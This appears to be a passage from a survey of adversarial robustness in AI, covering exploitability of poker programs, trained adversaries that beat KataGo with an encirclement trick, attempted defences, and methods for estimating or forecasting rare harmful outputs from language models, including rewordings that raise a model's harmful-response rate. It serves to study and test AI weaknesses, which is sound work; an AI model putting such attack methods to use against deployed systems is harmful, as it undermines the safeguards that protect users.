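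Adding a component that guessed an opponent's hidden cards from the opponent's actions raised exploitability from 0.91 to 1.21 in Leduc poker and from 0.47 to 0.57 in liar's dice. Such guessing is sensible against most players, but an opponent who knows about it can bluff. In Leduc, the component made the complete system more exploitable than a player who folds every hand.

In the Princeton dissertation *Reinforcement Learning*, Ding (2026) rated a set of agents and trained adversaries against the same agents. The agents played the video game Street Fighter II and came from five training methods, which differed mainly in the opponents an agent practised against. Ding froze the highest-rated agents from each method and trained a new adversary against each one until the adversary stopped improving. Each cell of the table gives the figure for the agent on the left of the screen, then the figure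 for the agent on the right.

| Training method | Elo rating | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| League training | 1682 / 1503 | 94% / 94% |
| Policy-space response oracles | 1262 / 1517 | 97% / 88% |
| Independent learning | 1082 / 1164 | 96% / 91% |
| Two-timescale learning | 1080 / 919 | 96% / 90% |
| Fictitious self-play | 1079 / 1150 | 100% / 95% |

The best left-hand agent is rated 600 points above the worst, a lead that should mean winning about 97% of games between them. This lead made hardly any difference against the adversaries, which won at least 88% of the time against every agent. On the right-hand side, the agent rated 919 did slightly better against its adversary than the one rated 1503, though the difference is within the margin of error. Human players also found simple strategies that beat the agents fairly consistently.

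### What random trials can establish

Testers who cannot train an adversary often run a large number of trials and count the failures. If a system fails with probability $p$ on each independent trial, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 trials is $(1-p)^{300}$. This falls to 5% when

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.01.$$

A tester who sees no failures in 300 trials can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. In general, the bound is roughly $3/n$ after $n$ trials without a failure, so showing that a system fails less than once in a million trials takes about three million failure-free trials.

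The calculation requires independent trials. Three hundred rewordings of the same question may all succeed or fail together, in which case they provide little more evidence than one trial. The trials must also be drawn at random from a stated source of inputs, and the bound holds only for that source. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) measured how often language models produce extremely long or repetitive output in response to randomly generated prompts. They found that the probabilities varied substantially with how the prompts were generated, even for the same model, and they warn against reading their figures as estimates of how often the behaviour would occur in ordinary use.

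The bound doesn't apply to an opponent who chooses the trials, because he can repeat any input that works. Even an opponent who knows nothing and picks inputs at random has a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 tries against a system that fails on 1% of inputs. Small changes in wording can greatly raise the chance of failure. When Angell and colleagues had another model reword each of their harmful requests in 25 ways, without trying to trick the target model, one rewording raised Llama-3.1-8B's estimated chance of giving a harmful response from about one in eight million to 28%. Defences that pass a fixed set of tests often fail once attackers adapt to them, as the security researcher Nicholas Carlini recounts in *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*.

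Carlini recommends thinking about adversaries even for people who worry only about accidents. He argues that if someone trying to make a model misbehave cannot do it, chance will not do it either. That is right for a perfect adversary, but a real one may search in the wrong place, and a model that answers billions of requests may then fail in a way the adversary missed. A deliberate search also does not show how often a failure would occur without an adversary, so testers who care about accidents need random trials as well.

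### Forecasting rare failures

Testers can estimate how often rare failures occur without running millions of trials. Angell and colleagues make an unsafe version of the model by altering its internal activity, collect harmful responses from it, and correct for the alteration. If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely as the original to produce a particular response, that response counts as a thousandth of a failure. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. This method needs access to the model's weights. Eshra and colleagues use a staged search that works without them. A tester might keep the worst tenth of a batch of prompts, generate similar prompts that are at least as bad, and repeat. After three rounds, the remaining prompts represent the worst thousandth of prompts from the original source.

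A more ambitious approach predicts failures that have not yet appeared. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from the probability $p$ that a given query produces the bad behaviour. Most queries have a tiny $p$, but in a large deployment the worst query matters most, and it gets worse as the number of queries grows. They convert each probability to a score,

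$$\psi = -\log(-\log p),$$

and find that among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls roughly along a straight line. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in a test and extend it.

$-\log p$ for the worst query shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. For example, if one test query in 100 has at least a 0.01% chance of producing the behaviour, and one in 1,000 has at least a 0.1% chance, then $-\log p$ falls from 9.2 to 6.9, or 0.75 times its earlier value. Two more tenfold increases bring it to 3.9, so the worst query in 100,000 is forecast to have about a 2% chance of producing the behaviour.

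Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for help with dangerous chemicals and biological agents. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. That is useful for deciding whether to worry, but the margin is wide. A forecast of 2% would still count as accurate if the true value were 0.2% or 20%.

The method assumes that test queries and deployment queries come from the same source. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) explains why the forecast can be wrong even when this assumption holds. If one query in a hundred million makes the model misbehave, a test of a million queries will probably contain none of them, while a deployment of ten billion will contain about a hundred. The line then describes only the common kinds of query. The forecast can also be too low if the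 highest scores rise faster than a straight line.

Schwarzer and Niekum found such errors with prompts that users had sent to chatbots and that were labeled "toxic". They forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its response with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried. Their remedy, training the model itself until the forecast fits, cut the squared error by factors of 14 to 60 in their two main experiments.

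These forecasts don't cover an opponent who adapts. Jones and colleagues explicitly limit their study of misuse to people who don't adjust their queries to the model's behaviour. Someone who studies the model will look for the rare kinds of input that make the forecast too low.

### What a usable report must state

A claim that a system "withstood 99% of attacks" could be true of almost any system, given weak enough attacks. For anyone else to use the result, the report needs five things:

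- The threat model, including what the adversary knew about the victim and what it could do. The adversary in Go used AlphaZero's own move probabilities, which a rival who could only watch its games would not have. Timbers and colleagues accept that ordinary results may matter more than the worst case if opponents cannot realistically probe a system.
- The adversary budget. For a trained adversary, this means the computing power that went into training it and the computing power that each side used per move. It should include the methods that failed, since a weakness that took ten approaches to find is different from one that the first approach found.
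- The number of attempts, and whether one success in a series counts as a success for the whole series. It also matters whether the system could notice the failed attempts and respond to them.
- The failure criterion, which testers should settle before they see the results. Angell and colleagues used another model to grade responses on a five-step scale from 0 to 1 and counted 0.75 or more as harmful, but they acknowledge that such graders make mistakes. Carlini doubts that anyone can write down a mathematical function that picks out every response containing instructions for a bomb.
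- The uncertainty. If the best adversary wins 180 of 200 fresh games, its true win rate is probably between 85% and 94%. That range applies only to this adversary, and a better one might win more.

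## Poker programs: tournament rank and exploitability

Poker allows an unusually direct comparison of skill and worst-case robustness, because researchers have measured both on the same programs. The Annual Computer Poker Competition, which began in 2006, ranked programs by having them play each other. Researchers later calculated how much the most damaging opponent could win from some entrants.

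Heads-up Texas hold'em is poker for two players. Each gets two private cards, and five public cards then appear in three stages, with a round of betting before the first stage and after each one. A player facing a bet can fold (give up the hand and the chips in the pot), call (match the bet) or raise it. If nobody folds, the best five-card hand wins. The rules fix the size of each bet in the limit version, while players in the no-limit version can bet any number of their remaining chips.

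Before each hand, one player must put in a bet called the big blind and the other must put in half as much. Researchers report results in thousandths of a big blind (mbb) per hand. A player who always folds loses 1,000 mbb on one hand and 500 on the next, an average of 750. Professionals aim to win at least 50 mbb per hand.

### Exact exploitability in limit poker

In 2010 even the limit game was too large for anyone to solve. Most designers built a smaller game by grouping similar hands, so that a pair of sevens and a pair of eights might count as the same hand. They computed a near-equilibrium strategy for the smaller game and used it in the real one. The strategy could be almost unexploitable in the smaller game but still have large weaknesses in the real one.

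Measuring those weaknesses exactly required computing a best response. The usual method visits every state of the game, which would have taken ten years at three billion states a second. Johanson and colleagues cut this to about a day in 2011. Their program stepped through only the possible sequences of bets and public cards. At each point it looked up the strategy being measured once and reused the result for every hand the best responder might hold, up to 1,326 in all. It also sorted hands by strength to score them all in one pass, and treated hands as identical if they differed only in suits that didn't matter. Finally, it split the game into 24,570 independent parts that 72 processors could work on in parallel.

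They tested more than three dozen strategies, including seven entrants from the 2010 competition. The table lists each entrant's exploitability and its result against Rockhopper, which won the main event.

| Program | Result against Rockhopper (mbb per hand) | Exploitability (mbb per hand) |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean.IRO | −3 ± 2 | 135 |
| Hyperborean.TBR | −1 ± 4 | 141 |
| GGValuta | −7 ± 2 | 237 |
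| Rockhopper | 0 | 300 |
| GS6.IRO | −37 ± 6 | 318 |
| PULPO | −9 ± 2 | 399 |
| Littlerock | −77 ± 5 | 422 |

Rockhopper beat Hyperborean.IRO by only 3 mbb and was more than twice as exploitable. A second event rewarded total winnings against all the other entrants, and PULPO won it despite being the second most exploitable program in the table. Instead of approximating an equilibrium, PULPO used an exploitable strategy that won more from weak opponents. *Robust Strategies and Counter-Strategies* (Johanson, 2016) reports that PULPO won 125 from Littlerock, while Hyperborean.IRO won only 70. An exploitable program can therefore win a tournament if no other entrant tries to exploit it.

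Skill and robustness were still related. The rank correlation between the two columns is about 0.7, although seven programs are too few to estimate its true size well. In the 2012 competition, Slumbot won both events and was the least exploitable of the four programs Johanson tested, at 91 mbb.

Davis (2015) objects that exploitability is a limited measure of a strategy's strength because it ignores how likely the worst case is. Johanson and his co-authors had already accepted part of this point in 2011, when they thought that an opponent who didn't know Hyperborean.IRO's complete strategy in advance was unlikely to win the full 135 from it. The best response was computed with white-box access to the strategy, which no entrant in the competition had.

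Their other experiments tested what makes a program less exploitable. Dividing hands into more, smaller groups consistently helped. With longer training, a program's exploitability in the simplified game it trained on kept falling, but its exploitability in the real game fell quickly and then slowly rose, because its strategy was overfitting to the simplified game.

Polaris, which narrowly beat professionals in 2008, included strategies trained to play more aggressively through distorted payoffs, such as a 7% bonus for winning. The strategy with the 7% bonus was slightly less exploitable than the undistorted version, at 227 mbb against 235. Its designers had expected the distorted strategies to do better against weak players but to be somewhat less safe. One possible explanation is that the distortion hid some of the errors caused by grouping hands.

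### Cepheus, a nearly unexploitable program

In *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (2017), Bowling, Burch and colleagues describe Cepheus, a program they first presented in 2015. Cepheus did not group hands together, and computing its strategy took 900 processor-years. Its exploitability is 0.986 mbb per hand. A player who used the perfect counter-strategy for 200 hands an hour, twelve hours a day, for seventy years would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of finishing behind.

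Cepheus gave researchers an almost perfect opponent for the older programs. The table shows versions of Hyperborean, from the University of Alberta.

| Year of Hyperborean | Exploitability (mbb per hand) | Loss to Cepheus (mbb per hand) |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 298 | 27 |
| 2008 | 267 | 23 |
| 2009 | 441 | 19 |
| 2010 | 135 | 11 |
| 2011 | 106 | 8 |

In most years the program became both better and less exploitable. The 2009 version did better against Cepheus than its predecessor but was far more exploitable. Its designers had solved the game in separate pieces, which let them use much smaller groups of hands but gave no guarantee about how exploitable the combined strategy would be.

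Cepheus won only 19 mbb per hand from the 2009 version, although a best response would have won 441. A program playing an equilibrium strategy profits from some of its opponent's mistakes, but it does not search for them or try to provoke more. Against visitors to its website who played at least 500 hands, Cepheus still won 225 mbb per hand from the weakest fifth and 87 from the strongest fifth.

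### Local best response in no-limit poker

No-limit poker is too large for an exact best response, so Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, devised a cheap adversary called local best response. It needs the victim's probability of taking each action with each possible hand. It then plays ordinary hands of poker as follows:

1. At the start, it treats every hand the victim could hold as equally likely.
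2. After each of the victim's actions, it multiplies the probability of each hand by the chance that the victim would have acted that way with it, and rescales the results to add up to one.
3. When it has to act, it estimates the value of calling and of several sizes of raise. It assumes that the victim may fold to a raise but that nobody will bet again after that.
4. It takes the action with the highest value, or folds if none is worth more than zero.

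If the pot contains $P$ chips, calling costs $c$ and the adversary has a chance $w$ of winning the hand, then calling is worth

$$wP - (1-w)c.$$

For a raise of $a$, let $f$ be the chance that the victim folds and $w'$ the adversary's chance of winning if the victim doesn't. The raise is worth

$$fP + (1-f)\big[w'(P+a) - (1-w')(c+a)\big].$$

Suppose the pot is 300 chips, calling costs 100 and the adversary has a 40% chance of winning. Calling is worth 120 − 60 = 60 chips on average. If the victim would fold half the time to a raise of a further 300, and the adversary would win 30% of the remaining hands, raising is worth 150 − 50 = 100 chips on average. The adversary therefore raises, even though it will probably lose if the victim calls.

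This adversary's average winnings, like any adversary's, are only a lower bound on the victim's exploitability. The bound can be very loose, since this adversary looks only one action ahead and tends to bet too early. With 56 bet options available from the start, it won 619 mbb per hand from the 2013 version of Hyperborean. When Lisý and Bowling allowed those bets only in the last two rounds, it won 5,062 mbb per hand.

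Each match between the top three programs in the 2016 competition was decided by less than 24 mbb per hand. Lisý and Bowling tested the second- and third-place programs, Slumbot and Act1, along with two older versions of Hyperborean. All four grouped similar cards, and each lost more than 3,000 mbb per hand to the adversary, over four times what it would have lost by folding every hand. Lisý and Bowling could not test the winner, but they expected it to be highly exploitable too, because its designers had simplified its strategy to fit the competition's disk space limit.

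The adversary won most of this money with bet sizes that the programs' strategies covered, so the main cause was the grouping of cards. But Lisý and Bowling also tested a program that distinguished every hand, and it could still be exploited. Its strategy covered only two bet sizes, a bet equal to the pot and a bet of all its chips, and it treated any other bet as one of the options it covered. Against this program the adversary lost 536 mbb when it could use only those two bet sizes, and won 2,403 mbb when it could use others.

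Opponents without access to a program's strategy have won much less. In 2015 a team of professionals beat Claudico, another program that grouped cards, by 91 mbb over 80,000 hands. Players regard that as a huge margin, but it is far below 3,000. Nobody ran local best response on Claudico, so the comparison only suggests that the professionals found a small part of what a white-box adversary could have used.

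### DeepStack and later programs

Within months of that test, two programs had beaten professionals at no-limit poker. *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) describes one that works out a new strategy each time it has to act, instead of preparing a complete strategy in advance. It starts from the exact cards and bets on the table and looks a limited distance ahead, and a neural network estimates what each hand would be worth beyond that point. The program then takes one action and discards the strategy. It never has to treat an unfamiliar bet as a familiar one, which was the weakness of the program that had only two bet sizes.

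The approach comes with a theoretical guarantee. If the network's errors are smaller than $\epsilon$ and the program refines each strategy $T$ times, then its exploitability is less than

$$k_1\epsilon + \frac{k_2}{\sqrt{T}},$$

where $k_1$ and $k_2$ are constants that depend on the game. The guarantee doesn't cover DeepStack as it actually played, because it considered only a few bet sizes in order to act within seconds.

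DeepStack played 44,852 hands against thirty-three professionals and won 492 thousandths of a big blind (mbb) per hand, or 486 after an adjustment for luck. This is strong evidence of skill but weaker evidence of robustness, because each professional had at most 3,000 hands to find a weakness, and only eleven played all 3,000.

Local best response did no better, losing at least 350 mbb per hand to DeepStack in every setting that Moravčík and colleagues tried. Such a loss does not always show that a program is hard to exploit. Local best response also lost to the program with two bet sizes when restricted to the familiar bets, although an exact best response under the same restriction would have won 90 mbb per hand. But DeepStack won even when local best response could use its full range of bets. DeepStack therefore lacked the weaknesses that local best response could find in earlier programs,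 though a better adversary might still find others.

The other program, Libratus, beat four top professionals in January 2017. It used a prepared strategy early in each hand and recalculated it later. Brown and Sandholm report in *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* that repeating the recalculation as the hand progresses leads to far lower exploitability.

By 2026 the strongest program of this kind came from GTO Wizard, a company that sells poker training software. According to *PokerSkill* (2026), it beats Slumbot by 194 ± 41 mbb per hand. Local best response had won about twenty times as much from the 2016 version of Slumbot. *PokerSkill* also presents a language-model agent that follows written poker rules, without special training or a program that calculates strategies for it. The agent's results against a leading program are within the range achieved by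 programs built on such calculations. These results measure skill, and a white-box search for the agent's weaknesses could produce very different ones.

### Exploiting weak players without becoming exploitable

To win more from weak opponents, a program has to depart from equilibrium, which means other opponents could exploit it. For example, someone who always plays paper against the rock-paper-scissors player who chooses rock half the time wins an average of 0.25 a round, the most anyone can win from her. But if she notices and switches to scissors, he loses every round. If he instead plays paper two-thirds of the time and rock one-third, his average winnings fall by a third, to about 0.17 a round, but the most anyone can win from him falls by two-thirds, to about 0.33 a round.

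Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, developed a way to make this compromise in poker. Their method, called restricted Nash response, starts from a model $m$ of how the opponent plays. It assumes that the opponent follows the model with probability $p$ and otherwise does whatever is most damaging. The program then chooses the strategy $s$ that maximises

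$$p\,u(s, m) + (1-p)\min_o u(s, o).$$

*Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) describes this as a game that begins with a weighted coin toss, whose result only the opponent sees. When $p$ is 0, the solution is an equilibrium strategy, and when $p$ is 1, it is a best response to the model. In the rock-paper-scissors example, the solution is to play uniformly if $p$ is below 2/3, the mixture of paper and rock if it is between 2/3 and 8/9, and only paper if it is above 8/9. The three researchers proved that no strategy wins more from the modelled opponent without being more exploitable than the solution.

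They tested the method in limit hold'em, typically building each model from five million hands of the opponent's play. They chose $p$ so that each restricted response had an exploitability of about 100 mbb in the simplified game used for the calculation, though its exploitability in the real game may have differed. For each opponent, the table gives the winnings of a near-equilibrium program and of the two kinds of counter-strategy designed for that opponent.

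| Opponent | Near-equilibrium program | Best response to the model | Restricted response |
|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 36 | 137 | 85 |
| PsOpti6 | 123 | 330 | 234 |
| A60 | 93 | 2,170 | 582 |
| A80 | 41 | 1,048 | 293 |
| S1239 | 70 | 106 | 111 |
| S1399 | 68 | 118 | 112 |
| S2298 | 17 | 33 | 31 |

The near-equilibrium program beat all seven opponents, but by much less than the maximum possible. It won only 93 mbb per hand from A60, a failed experiment that a best response could beat for over 2,000 mbb per hand. A safe program can therefore win far less from weak players than a program that takes risks.

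The best responses did badly against opponents they weren't designed for. The one designed for A60 lost to each of the other six opponents and to the near-equilibrium program, by between 305 and 701 mbb. The restricted response to A60 won about a quarter as much from A60 but never lost more than 45 mbb. The researchers tried different values of $p$ and found that accepting slightly lower winnings usually made a response much less exploitable.

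Restricted responses also worked against unfamiliar opponents. The researchers built a program that switched between four of them based on its results so far, and tested it against two programs from the 2006 competition that it had no model of. It won more than the near-equilibrium program. A similar program that switched between ordinary best responses did poorly.

Ordinary players also have weaknesses that a program can exploit. Johanson and Bowling's *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies* presents a related method for exploiting an opponent from limited data. Johanson later applied it to a million hands that visitors to a play-money website had played against Polaris, treating all the visitors as one opponent. The resulting program grouped cards much more crudely than the latest Polaris, but it won 341 mbb per hand on the same website, while versions of Polaris won between 120 and 155.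 The comparison was not controlled, since different people may have played the different programs.

People can now buy tools for the same purpose. *GTO Wizard Launches Major Updates to its PLO Solver* (Pitt, 2026) reports that GTO Wizard's software for Omaha, a related form of poker, lets players enter an opponent's mistakes and practise exploiting them.

A program that learns from its opponents gives them a new way to attack it. An opponent can play badly in small pots until the program has adapted to his mistakes, then change his style when the pots are large. Sam Ganzfried and Tuomas Sandholm studied a strict protection called safe opponent exploitation, in which a player tries to exploit opponents while still guaranteeing at least the value of the game on average. One way to do this is to risk only what the opponent has already given away through mistakes. If an opponent folds a hand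 that cannot lose, he gives up money even to an equilibrium player, who can then risk that amount trying to exploit him. This does not work in rock-paper-scissors, because an equilibrium player, who chooses each move with equal probability, breaks even whatever her opponent does.

*Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023) notes that this approach has worked in small games, where the equilibrium is typically known in advance, but that existing ways of computing equilibria don't scale to no-limit hold'em. Other researchers have relaxed the guarantee or tried to compute the compromise faster. The method in *Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games* (Milec, Kubíček and Lisý, 2021) calculates robust responses during play and did better against Slumbot than earlier methods. *Agents That Certify Their Own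 Exploits* (2026) ties the use of restricted responses to the program's confidence in its model of the opponent.

*Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (2024) argues that the strict guarantee is too demanding in large games, where even programs that don't try to exploit opponents are exploitable. It proposes that adapting to an opponent should not make a program more exploitable than it already was. This is a sensible test of the adaptation but a weak measure of the program's overall safety, because a program that already loses 4,000 mbb per hand to its most damaging opponent could pass without reducing that loss.

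## Go programs: superhuman play and cheap defeats

Most of the poker programs that lost heavily to local best response had taken shortcuts, such as treating different hands as the same. The Go program KataGo is a harder test of whether skill protects a system from exploitation. In 2022 it was the strongest publicly available Go program and far better than any human. It had learned by playing against itself, which should have exposed any weakness that was easy to find. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, chose to attack it because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. They trained an adversary that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, even though the adversary plays Go badly enough to lose to amateurs.

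In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Stones never move, but a player can capture a connected group of enemy stones by occupying all the empty points next to it, which are called its liberties.

KataGo combines a neural network with a search. For any position, the network gives a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of who will win. The search then explores possible continuations, and its size is the number of visits, roughly how many positions the program examines before each move. Without search, the version that Wang and colleagues attacked was about as strong as a top-100 European player. They estimate that with 4,096 visits it was already much stronger than the best humans.

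### How the adversary learned to win

During a game, the adversary could only place stones or pass, like any other player. Wang and colleagues trained it with gray-box access, which let them run KataGo's network on any position but not see its weights. Anyone who can run a copy of a program has at least this much access to it.

Their training method, victim-play, pitted the adversary against a frozen copy of KataGo and resembles the method Timbers and colleagues used against AlphaZero. The adversary learned only from its own moves, so that it would exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. To save computing power, it predicted KataGo's replies as if KataGo did no searching, which worked well even when the real opponent searched.

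The adversary's network started with random weights, so it would have lost almost every early game against a strong opponent. Wang and colleagues therefore used a curriculum. The adversary first faced an early version from KataGo's published training history, and moved on to a later version whenever it was winning often enough. Once it could beat the latest version playing without search, they raised KataGo's visits in steps, up to 131,072 per move.

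The first adversary exploited the way games end. A Go game ends when both players pass in turn. Under the scoring rules KataGo was set to use, a player gets no points for territory that still contains enemy stones, even hopeless ones that human players would agree to remove. The adversary secured one corner, left stray stones in KataGo's much larger territory and waited for KataGo to pass. It won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. Its training used 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo's. Wang and colleagues easily fixed this weakness by adding a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while the result could still change, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

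They then repeated the training against the patched program and got an adversary that played quite differently. The table gives the results for this new adversary, using 600 visits per move, against the latest KataGo network with the patch removed.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
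| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

At ten million visits, KataGo examined nearly 17,000 times as many positions as the adversary, and would need over an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware. Fifty games is a small sample, so the adversary's true win rate in the last row could be anywhere from about 58% to 84%, but even 58% would mean KataGo lost more often than it won. More search clearly helped KataGo, but the adversary gained nothing from going beyond 600 visits, so its strategy probably does not depend on searching further ahead.

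Training this second adversary took the equivalent of 2,223 days on a single V100, a type of data-centre chip. Wang and colleagues estimated that this was 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. Tseng and colleagues later made a higher estimate of KataGo's training compute, which lowers the share to 10%.

### The encirclement trick

*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, gives human players instructions for the trick that the second adversary uses to win. The attacker builds a small group of stones inside an area that KataGo controls. KataGo surrounds the group with stones that link up into a ring. The attacker then loosely surrounds the ring from the outside, cutting it off from the rest of KataGo's stones, and starts to fill the ring's liberties one by one.

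A competent human would see that the ring was in danger and save it, for example by capturing the small group in the middle. KataGo plays elsewhere, often making the slack moves typical of a program that is far ahead. When the ring loses its last liberty, KataGo loses the whole ring and therefore the game. For most of the game, KataGo's network typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often falls sharply only one move before the capture.

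David Wu, who created KataGo, offered an explanation in the discussion below the post. KataGo's network is convolutional, so each layer combines information only from neighbouring points. To count the liberties of a long group, the network has to pass a running total from stone to stone, one layer at a time. For example, if the total for the stones to the east is three liberties, the network adds one for the current stone and passes four to the next stone west.

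This method gives the right answer for a group shaped like a line or a branching tree. In a ring, the total can travel back round to where it started, so the network counts the same liberties again. A ring with five liberties left might look as safe as a group with ten or fifteen. A correct method would have to track which stones it had already counted, which is harder to learn. Training gave the network little reason to learn it, because large rings whose safety is in doubt come up, by Wu's estimate, in fewer than one in 1,000 ordinary games.

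The post's author doubted that this was the full explanation, since KataGo can solve other problems involving surrounded groups. Wu replied that these successes support his explanation, because KataGo fails specifically when there is a ring. In many of the positions that KataGo misjudged, the mistake disappeared when he edited the board to break the ring, even if the inner group remained surrounded. He was more than 70% confident that the type of network and the shortage of examples together were the main reason for the weakness.

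Wang and colleagues found some support for this inside the network. They compared its internal activity on two positions that differed by one stone, one with a complete ring and one without. The activity was fairly similar up to the twenty-fifth layer, but at the next layer a few channels differed greatly. Training KataGo on ring positions changed its activity in much the same places.

### Humans, other programs and amateurs

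Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur player, studied records of the adversary's games and learned to carry out the trick without a computer's help during play. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public Go server. He won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a handicap with which a human professional would beat practically any opponent. He also beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, when they used 100,000 visits per move. Other people have since used the trick against several programs, including FineArt, whose code is not public. An attacker can therefore develop an exploit on a publicly available program and use it against one they cannot inspect.

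The adversary did much worse against programs it had not trained against, winning 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. It was still using KataGo's network to predict their moves. A member of the research team argued in the forum discussion that even these win rates are evidence of a flaw in the programs. A human who won 3.5% of games against the world's top player would normally rank among the best 250 in the world, but the team member, who described himself as a weak amateur, could beat the adversary.

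The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats every human who doesn't know the trick, and many of those humans beat the adversary. One theory of games predicts that such non-transitivity is rare at this level of play. The non-transitivity explains how the weakness stayed hidden even though enthusiasts and professionals had practised against KataGo and used it to analyse games since 2019. Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited KataGo in this way.

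### Three attempts at a defence

In December 2022 KataGo's developers began adversarial training, in which a system trains on attacks so that it learns to withstand them. They started 0.08% of KataGo's practice games from positions in which the encirclement had already begun. By May 2023 the original adversary won none of 50 games against the new version, even when KataGo used only 32 visits. But Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, with about half as much computing power as they had already used, and it won 47% of its games when KataGo used 4,096 visits and 7 of 40 games when KataGo used 100,000.

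Tseng and colleagues tested later versions of this defence and two other defences. They trained new adversaries to attack each defended program, again with gray-box access. The last column of the table gives the computing power used to train the adversary as a share of that used to train the program. The adversary's total includes the training of any earlier adversary it started from.

| Defended program | New adversary | Program's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Relative compute |
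|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift attack | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| | Ring attack | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| | Ring attack | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring attack from the ninth round | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| | Ring attack from the ninth round | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
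| | Separately trained ring attack | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| | Separately trained ring attack | 4,096 | 4% | 5% |
| | Ring attack that begins by passing | 512 | 91% | 9% |
| | Ring attack that begins by passing | 4,096 | 5% | 9% |
| Vision transformer | Ring attack | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The KataGo of December 2023 had trained on ring positions for a year. One of the new adversaries beat it without making a ring, by setting up a position in which KataGo gave away two stones for no reason and then could not take one back, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. In February 2024 KataGo's main developer added positions from this gift attack and the latest ring attack to the training. By May the gift adversary's win rate at 512 visits had fallen from 91% to 0% over 200 games, and the ring adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%. Tseng and colleagues then trained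 the adversary from 2023 against the May version for the equivalent of another 293 chip-days, less than 1% of the compute used to train that KataGo, after which the adversary won 75% of its games.

For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues trained the program and the adversary in turn for nine rounds, starting from the KataGo network and ring adversary of 2022. In each round the program played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself, and then the adversary trained against the improved program. The program learned quickly, and in later rounds it could still beat the adversaries from earlier ones. But it lost to new variants. Most of these differed only in details such as the size of the ring or the arrangement of stones inside it, and a human would see them all as the same trick.

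The nine rounds gave the program partial protection but made it worse at ordinary Go. The undefended network it started from beat it in 66% of games when both used 4,096 visits, a difference of about 115 Elo points. Tseng and colleagues had expected to lose some strength because they devoted so much of the training to attacks. KataGo's developers devoted only a few tenths of a percent of training to them, to preserve playing strength.

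The third defence tested Wu's explanation. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program based on a vision transformer. In this type of network, any point on the board can exchange information directly with any other, so the program did not have to pass counts from neighbour to neighbour and might have avoided the mistake. It reached roughly the level of top human players at 32,768 visits and won two of its three games against professionals. The original adversary, which had never played it, still won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits, and a retrained version won 78% at 65,536 visits.

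So the weakness doesn't depend on convolution. The other half of Wu's explanation, the shortage of large rings in training games, could still be right. Tseng and colleagues suspect training by self-play, since a program that only plays opponents with the same weakness doesn't need to learn about rings. Training their adversary, however, took more than four times as much computing power as training the transformer it attacked. Most of that went into its earlier training against KataGo, but the retraining alone took over 70% as much as training the transformer.

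Adding transformer layers to a convolutional network may make it somewhat more robust. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained a convolutional network and a mixed network with both kinds of layers on a million human games. On 24 recorded games by the original ring adversary, the attack had a 70% chance of working against the convolutional network and a 24% chance against the mixed one. The mixed network also played Go better. But KataGo's repeated patches suggest that resisting old attacks is weak evidence that a network will resist new ones.

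More search made every defended program harder to beat, but by very different amounts. Two of the adversaries trained against the nine-round program almost stopped winning when its search rose from 512 to 4,096 visits. But against the adversary from the ninth round, a further sixteenfold increase to 65,536 visits reduced the program's loss rate only from 59% to 42%. Tseng and colleagues found that the programs needed more search to beat their strongest adversaries than to beat copies of themselves. None of the defended programs was human-robust, since an amateur could avoid these defeats almost every time.

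Go programs may not have to be as vulnerable as they were in these experiments. Over the nine rounds, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to stop them. More efficient ways to generate attacks could let a defender train against many more, and Tseng and colleagues think that a large enough collection might protect a program fully. Their programs also stayed frozen while the adversary practised thousands of games against them. They suggest trying a program that keeps learning, since it could respond to an attack before the adversary had perfected it.

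### KataGo since 2024

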